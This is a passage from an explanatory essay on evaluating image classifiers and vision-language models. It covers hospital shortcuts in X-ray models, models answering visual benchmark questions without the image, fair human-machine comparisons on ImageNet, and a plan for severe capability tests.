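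Other results are more favourable. *CheXpedition* also mentions a breast-cancer model trained only on British images that still worked on American ones. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast that could reveal the label. It found them in a collection assembled by computer scientists but not in the three curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied the positive cases for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish training set, whose negative cases came from elsewhere. Combining a sound collection with another can therefore still produce a shortcut.

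A drop in accuracy doesn't prove a hospital shortcut either. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 model's AUC was 0.76 on one group of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second group's X-rays covered a longer part of the pandemic, so the patients or the disease may have changed. Estimating how common shortcuts are would require testing a random sample of systems in use, all in the same way.

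### Visual questions answered without the image

Researchers can test released vision-language products directly, though on benchmark questions rather than in daily use. On cue-conflict images, these models rely more on shape than ImageNet networks do. But when a benchmark asks questions in words, the models can score points without using the image.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested four commercial models, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on three medical and three general benchmarks. The researchers asked each question twice, once with the image or video and once without it, and didn't mention that anything was missing. They then calculated

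$$\text{mirage-score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the image}}{\text{accuracy with the image}}$$

The average mirage-score was 70–80%, so a model that got 80% of questions right with the images would still get 56–64% right without them. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. The score isn't corrected for lucky guesses, so on a test with four options per question, a model that scores 50% with the images and only guesses without them has a mirage-score of 25/50, or 50%. Guessing therefore inflates the scores somewhat, but it can explain a score near 99% only if the model does hardly better than guessing with the images too.

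*MMGist* (2026) reports that models given no images correctly answered 66.7% of the questions on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. It attributes this to questions whose wording or options leave only one plausible answer, and to questions that ask for facts the model learned in training. For example, a model can answer "Which organ in this diagram pumps blood?" without the diagram.

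*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026), the newest of these studies, reports that for 46.1% of questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. This way of counting is generous, because five models guessing independently among four options would produce at least one correct answer 76% of the time. The gain in accuracy from adding the image is more informative. It ranged from 1.2 percentage points in one subject area to 77.3 in another, so some parts of these benchmarks hardly test vision, while others depend on it.

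The paper also offers an explanation. If the question nearly determines the answer, a model that ignores the image has almost as low a training loss as one that uses it. Training also never includes a question whose image is missing, so nothing teaches the model to decline. The researchers suppose that the model then fills the gap with the images that its training data make likely:

$$p(a \mid q, \text{no image}) = \sum_v \hat{p}(v \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, v)$$

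Here *q* is the question, *a* is an answer, *v* is a possible image, and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the probability of that image given the question. Suppose 70% of the chest X-rays in the training data show disease, because people tend to publish striking images. If asked whether a missing X-ray is normal, the model would give "no" a probability of about 70%, even at a clinic where only 5% of patients are ill.

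These results don't show that a model ignores an image when it has one, and the BagNet results left a similar question open about ResNet-50. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan and Walter, 2026) tested this by removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens, which barely lowered the scores of several open models on a widely used benchmark. The models did use the images, and their internal support for the right answer could weaken even when the answer stayed the same. Much of that change did not show up in accuracy, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model uses fine detail.

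### Answers from memory

A vision-language model can also answer a question about an image from what it learned about the subject in training, instead of from the image itself. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked five models to count the legs in pictures of familiar animals that had been given an extra one, such as three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. Average accuracy was 2.12%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, got none right. It scored 1.96% on altered logos and 10.42% on altered flags. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

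The researchers conclude that the models rely on memorised knowledge instead of counting the legs in the image. An accuracy so close to zero suggests a systematic error, since random guesses between two and six would be right about a fifth of the time. But a model that failed to detect the extra leg would also answer "four". The researchers note that birds' thin legs may be harder to detect, and accuracy was lower for birds (1.01%). Asking the same models to count the legs of an invented creature or a stool would help show whether the errors come from failing to detect legs or from relying on memorised knowledge.

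The extra-leg test is quite similar to the ImageNet case. A model can predict four legs from a dog's head, much as a classifier can predict a cat from a sofa, and this works until someone makes a picture that breaks the pattern. Questions answered without any image differ from the ImageNet case because the shortcut can lie entirely in the words and in what the model has learned from text. An ImageNet classifier with no picture could only guess, and would be right once in 1,000 times, so even a shortcut has to use something in the picture.

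This difference makes the problem easier to detect. Testing whether an ImageNet classifier uses the sofa or the cat requires carefully altered pictures, whereas a benchmark's makers can find questions that don't need the image by testing models without it. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) introduces a Polish benchmark and includes this check, along with a second that keeps the image but removes the question. The second check matters for multiple-choice tests, where the answer options alone can reveal the answer.

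## Comparing people and machines fairly, and testing for capability

If a model answers a question as well without the picture as with it, the question doesn't test vision. When a classifier does need the picture, its abilities are harder to establish. Researchers usually compare it with people, but human accuracy depends on who the people are, how long they may look and which answers count as right.

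### How accurate people are on ImageNet

The often quoted human top-5 accuracy of 94.9% comes from a single annotator. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) compared people and machines more carefully in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of the researchers practised on 3,000 validation images and wrote a guide to easily confused categories. They then labelled 1,000 photographs from the validation set, mixed with 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer set that Recht and colleagues collected in almost the same way. They had no time limit and could consult the guide and 100 training photographs per category. An answer counted as right if it matched any label that reviewers had judged correct for the image.

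| Accuracy, % | All categories, ImageNet | All categories, ImageNetV2 | Objects only, ImageNet | Objects only, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Best network | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

The best network was trained on a billion Instagram pictures. On the original photographs, it was about as accurate as the people overall. On ImageNetV2, every network's accuracy fell by 5–8 points, while no person's changed by more than one point. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person beat the best network by 4 points on the original photographs and 11 on ImageNetV2.

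With one photograph per category, the object scores are based on only about 590 images per set, and picking the best of five people overstates human accuracy. But even person A, the least accurate overall, beat the best network on objects in both sets. Three of the five had reviewed the test images months earlier, but the two who hadn't did at least as well as the best network. The networks date from 2020 or before, so the results don't cover current models.

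Recht and colleagues thought that the ImageNetV2 photographs were a little harder. The human results count against this as a full explanation, though people may have made up for harder images by taking longer. The median labelling time was within a minute for 756 of the original photographs and 714 of the new ones.

People and networks also failed on different images. All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All the networks missed another 27, mostly of objects such as a cup or a nail. Only two images were missed by every person and every network. Shankar and colleagues therefore recommend separate scores for dogs, other animals and objects.

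### Errors that are really right answers

To decide which answers were right, three of the researchers reviewed every distinct first answer that 72 networks gave for about 40,000 images. Of the validation images they checked, 18.2% had more than one correct label. One photograph officially labeled "picket fence" shows a wedding party in front of the fence, so "gown" and "bow tie" are also correct. Some categories overlap. For example, an elephant with tusks is also a "tusker".

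Counting every correct label raised a typical network's score about 9 points above its top-1 accuracy. For a network with 80% top-1 accuracy, nearly half of the apparent errors would then be correct answers. Shankar and colleagues also cite an earlier audit in which top-1 accuracy understated the fuller score by as much as 13.2%, and an estimate that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird images are mislabeled. Expert review isn't final either, since after months of practice the researchers changed their own earlier labels for 239 of the 2,000 images in the human test.

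A rough calculation shows what this means for the best current scores. Suppose that 18.2% of images have exactly two right labels, the rest have one, and no official label is wrong. A classifier that always named something correct, but chose at random between two right labels, would have a top-1 accuracy of

$$81.8\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 18.2\% = 90.9\%$$

which is the score of the strongest specialist classifier mentioned so far. This isn't a hard limit, because the official label often names the most prominent object and a classifier can learn such habits. But above this level, part of any gain is likely to come from predicting which label the annotators chose.

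A gain of 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet is only 150 images, while about 9,000 of the 50,000 validation images probably have several right labels. To tell whether such a gain reflects better vision, one would have to look at the images on which the two classifiers differ. Larger gains are more trustworthy, because top-1 accuracy and the fuller score rose together almost perfectly among the 72 networks, which were published between 2012 and 2018.

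### Performance and competence

A classifier may also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when tested. For example, an English speaker who gets lost in a very long sentence still knows the grammar but has run out of working memory.

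Psychologists who study infants and animals design tests around such obstacles. Babies drop toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, so the dropping may only reflect poor motor control. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some signs but not the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than his failure to speak.

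Firestone supports treating networks the same way with a study of adversarial examples. The changes made to these images are often too small for the human eye to resolve, so it is unclear whether people would respond to them if they could see them. When researchers designed the changes to fool networks that received images through a model of the retina, an altered cat looked doglike to people too, and they called it a dog when they saw it only briefly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

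Researchers can also be unfair to machines by scoring them against an inflated idea of what people can do. Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. For example, it would be unfair to fault a network for missing the texture in a cue-conflict image without mentioning that people often miss it too.

Competence matters for a scientific claim about what a network has learned, but a hospital needs a network that performs well. A network that encodes the shape of a tumour but classifies by the hospital's marker in the image is of little use there until someone retrains it. People could also use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse any failure, unless they have to name the obstacle and show that removing it helps.

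### Right answers for the wrong reason

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) tell researchers to isolate the property under study, test people and machines under equivalent conditions, and check whether a result holds in other settings. They also warn against assuming that a task can be solved in only one way, or that a machine that succeeds does so as a person would.

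Their first experiment shows how easily this last mistake happens. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell pictures with a closed outline from pictures whose outline had a gap. People are thought to do this by following the whole outline. The network's accuracy was 99.95% on new pictures of the same kind but fell almost to chance on some versions with a different line colour or thickness.

A BagNet-33, limited to 33-pixel patches, reached nearly 90% on the same task. The distracting lines in the training pictures were all at least 32 pixels long, so a line that ended after a short stretch almost always belonged to an open outline. The BagNet apparently detected such ends. The ResNet-50 probably didn't rely on them much, because it still did well when the distracting lines were shorter, whereas the BagNet failed. The researchers had therefore found one method that works, but they still didn't know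 how the ResNet-50 solved the task.

Funke and colleagues also reversed an earlier result about small crops of photographs. Human recognition drops suddenly when a crop shrinks past a certain point. The average drop was 71 percentage points for people but only 14 for computer models, so the original researchers concluded that the models lacked features essential to human recognition. But those researchers had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues let a BagNet-33 select its own crops, its confidence in the right category dropped by 99 points. That figure may partly reflect how abruptly an overconfident network changes its answer, but the result removes the evidence that only people show a sudden drop.

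Firestone disagrees with Funke and colleagues about one supposedly deep difference between people and machines, the ability to learn whether two shapes are the same. Firestone cites a study in which nine convolutional networks could hardly learn this task, which people find trivial. Funke and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 that did it accurately, using far fewer images than the earlier study, so such networks can learn the task. But as with the closed outlines, success on new pictures of the same kind doesn't prove that the network learned what "same" means.

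### Time, answers and unfamiliar styles

People in the cue-conflict experiment saw each image for a fraction of a second, while Shankar and colleagues' labellers took a median of 26 seconds and up to 40 minutes. Only the longer time shows the best people can do, so a claim that a classifier "beats people" should give the viewing time. Firestone suggests that brief exposure might make people answer more like machines, for example by naming an object's surface instead of its shape, but people in the cue-conflict experiment still overwhelmingly chose the shape.

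The available answers can make a network seem stranger than it is. ImageNet networks confidently call some meaningless-looking patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", but they cannot answer "grey bars on a swirl". Firestone describes an experiment in which people chose between the network's label and one or more labels picked at random, and they chose the network's label more often than chance. The same could be true of the silhouettes filled with crosses, which many networks called "window screen". To find out, researchers could offer people that answer too, or restrict the networks to the everyday names people used.

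Unfamiliar image styles are harder to account for when comparing people and machines. Firestone points out that networks trained on stylised images came to classify by shape, and concludes that they could always have done so but ordinary photographs never required it. That doesn't quite follow, because the training could have created the ability. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith provide better evidence, since they recovered shape information from a standard network without changing its features.

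People have seen drawings all their lives, so it is reasonable to train a network on a style before testing it. If it still fails, as Baker and colleagues' networks did with shapes made of small elements, that is stronger evidence that it can't use overall shape. To conclude that it can't, researchers would need a failure of this kind, with suitable answer options, and would also need to show that a simple classifier can't recover overall shape from the network's features. Even then, a different method of training or testing might succeed. Success on images where no other cue would be enough would show that a network can use overall shape.

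### Should a classifier use the cues people use?

Arguably, it shouldn't matter whether people use a cue if it predicts the label, as colour does in stained tissue and texture does in satellite images. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning that cues in medical images are meaningful in combination, so making a network rely more on shape could worsen its performance. A classifier that uses different cues from people may also make up for human weaknesses. Only two of Shankar and colleagues' 2,000 images were misclassified by every person and every network, so people and networks could correct many of each other's mistakes if there were a way to tell which was right.

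The argument for classifiers using the same cues as people is that people need to anticipate when a classifier will fail. A biologist sorting camera-trap pictures will probably check the blurred ones and trust the classifier on the clear ones. If the classifier fails on a clear picture of a coyote because the rocks behind the animal are unfamiliar, nobody may notice. Results from Shankar and colleagues suggest that this concern is real. On the ImageNetV2 photographs that people labelled within a minute, the best network was wrong 7.7% of the time, while the five people were wrong between 0.3% and 2.5% of the time.

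It seems more useful to ask whether a cue will still work where the classifier is used than whether people use that cue. The colour of stained tissue may still indicate the right category if laboratories prepare the tissue in the same way. The metal marker on a hospital's X-rays won't, although people can see it. Human use is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a cue to be legitimate. It is still a helpful guide, because the cues people use for everyday objects have worked in many settings. People who will rely on the classifier without checking each answer have another reason to prefer cues they understand.

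For researchers who want a model of human vision, likeness to people is the goal. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that current networks explain almost no findings from psychology. They object to benchmarks that rank networks by how well they predict human answers or brain activity, because two systems can work differently even when one predicts the other perfectly, as a digital clock can with a mechanical one.

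Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on photographs with an added patch of pixels whose position indicated the category. When the patches were suitably placed, the similarities between the network's responses to different images matched those in monkey neurons as well as an ordinary ImageNet-trained network's did. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments instead, in which researchers change one property of the images and check whether people and networks respond in the same way.

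In published replies, researchers accepted much of the criticism but disagreed about the remedy. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, say the mismatch is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate, and they call for different data and learning methods. Linsley also led the study that found a declining match with monkey neurons, so their reply isn't independent support. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, would keep deep learning but give networks tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions. Bowers and colleagues also see a place for human-like networks, so the dispute is more about what counts as progress than about whether to use networks.

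Their criticism doesn't mean a classifier needs to resemble people to be useful. But their argument for controlled experiments applies to claims about capability too, since ImageNet accuracy also averages over images in which many cues vary together.

### A test plan

A developer might claim that a classifier recognises common animals and household objects by overall shape, in any style of picture that an adult can recognise within a second. A claim this specific prevents people from inferring "visual understanding" from ImageNet accuracy. The developer should also state which results would count against the claim, such as the classifier scoring no better on intact silhouettes than on ones with rearranged parts. Bowers and colleagues call a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. The drawback for the developer is having to make a narrower claim, which may turn out to be wrong.

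The next step is to vary the cues independently, since they usually agree in ordinary photographs. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* is a good example. It rendered 100 computer models of objects from 12 angles and combined each of the 1,200 views with 100 textures, once with shading and once without. Shading helped people mainly with unusual viewpoints and networks mainly with familiar ones, a difference that an overall score would have hidden.

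Varying the cues independently requires many images. Four cues that are each present or absent give 16 combinations. Using 500 images for each combination keeps the margin of error to about 4 points and brings the total to 8,000. The manipulations can also introduce artifacts, such as the seams in shuffled photographs. Burgert and colleagues used two methods for each cue, such as shuffling the pieces of a picture or rotating them in place. A result that appears with both methods is less likely to be a side effect of one of them.

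Developers should report the share of *all* images that the classifier gets right with each cue, since a ratio between cues can rise without any improvement, as it did under adversarial training. They should also report accuracy with the object removed, which shows how often the classifier can get the right answer from the background or the answer list alone. But several numbers don't produce a single ranking. If one classifier is better with silhouettes and another with blurred photographs, someone has to decide which matters more for the intended use.

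Developers need images from a different source to expose shortcuts such as the hospital cue. A second set like ImageNetV2 isn't enough, because it preserves most of the old associations. The new images should break the association that worries the developer, for example by showing collapsed lungs before doctors have inserted a chest tube. Such data are expensive, and experts may have to relabel them so that "pneumonia" means the same thing at both hospitals. Developers also need the controlled images, because a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the cue responsible.

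People should take the same test as the classifier, to show whether the images contain enough information to recognise the object. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that accurate claims about algorithms depend on such rigorous comparisons. For the example claim, participants would see each picture for a second and choose from the same answers as the classifier. A second group with unlimited time would show whether errors come from the short exposure or from the picture. If people disagree about what an image shows, the developer should remove the image or accept several answers. For specialised images the participants have to be experts. Careful labelling is also slow, and Shankar and colleagues' labellers needed a median of 36 hours for 2,000 images.

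Finally, developers should not have access to some tests, because a measure becomes weaker evidence of ability once developers use it to guide their work, as they have with shape bias. The hidden tests should include a different kind of test, since new images of a familiar kind would have the same weakness. For example, a developer might use silhouettes during development while an independent group keeps a set of visual anagrams for the final evaluation. Outsiders can't check the hidden images for mistakes, so they have to trust the group that keeps them. Each evaluation also reveals a little about the test, so the group would have to limit the number of attempts and eventually pay for new images.
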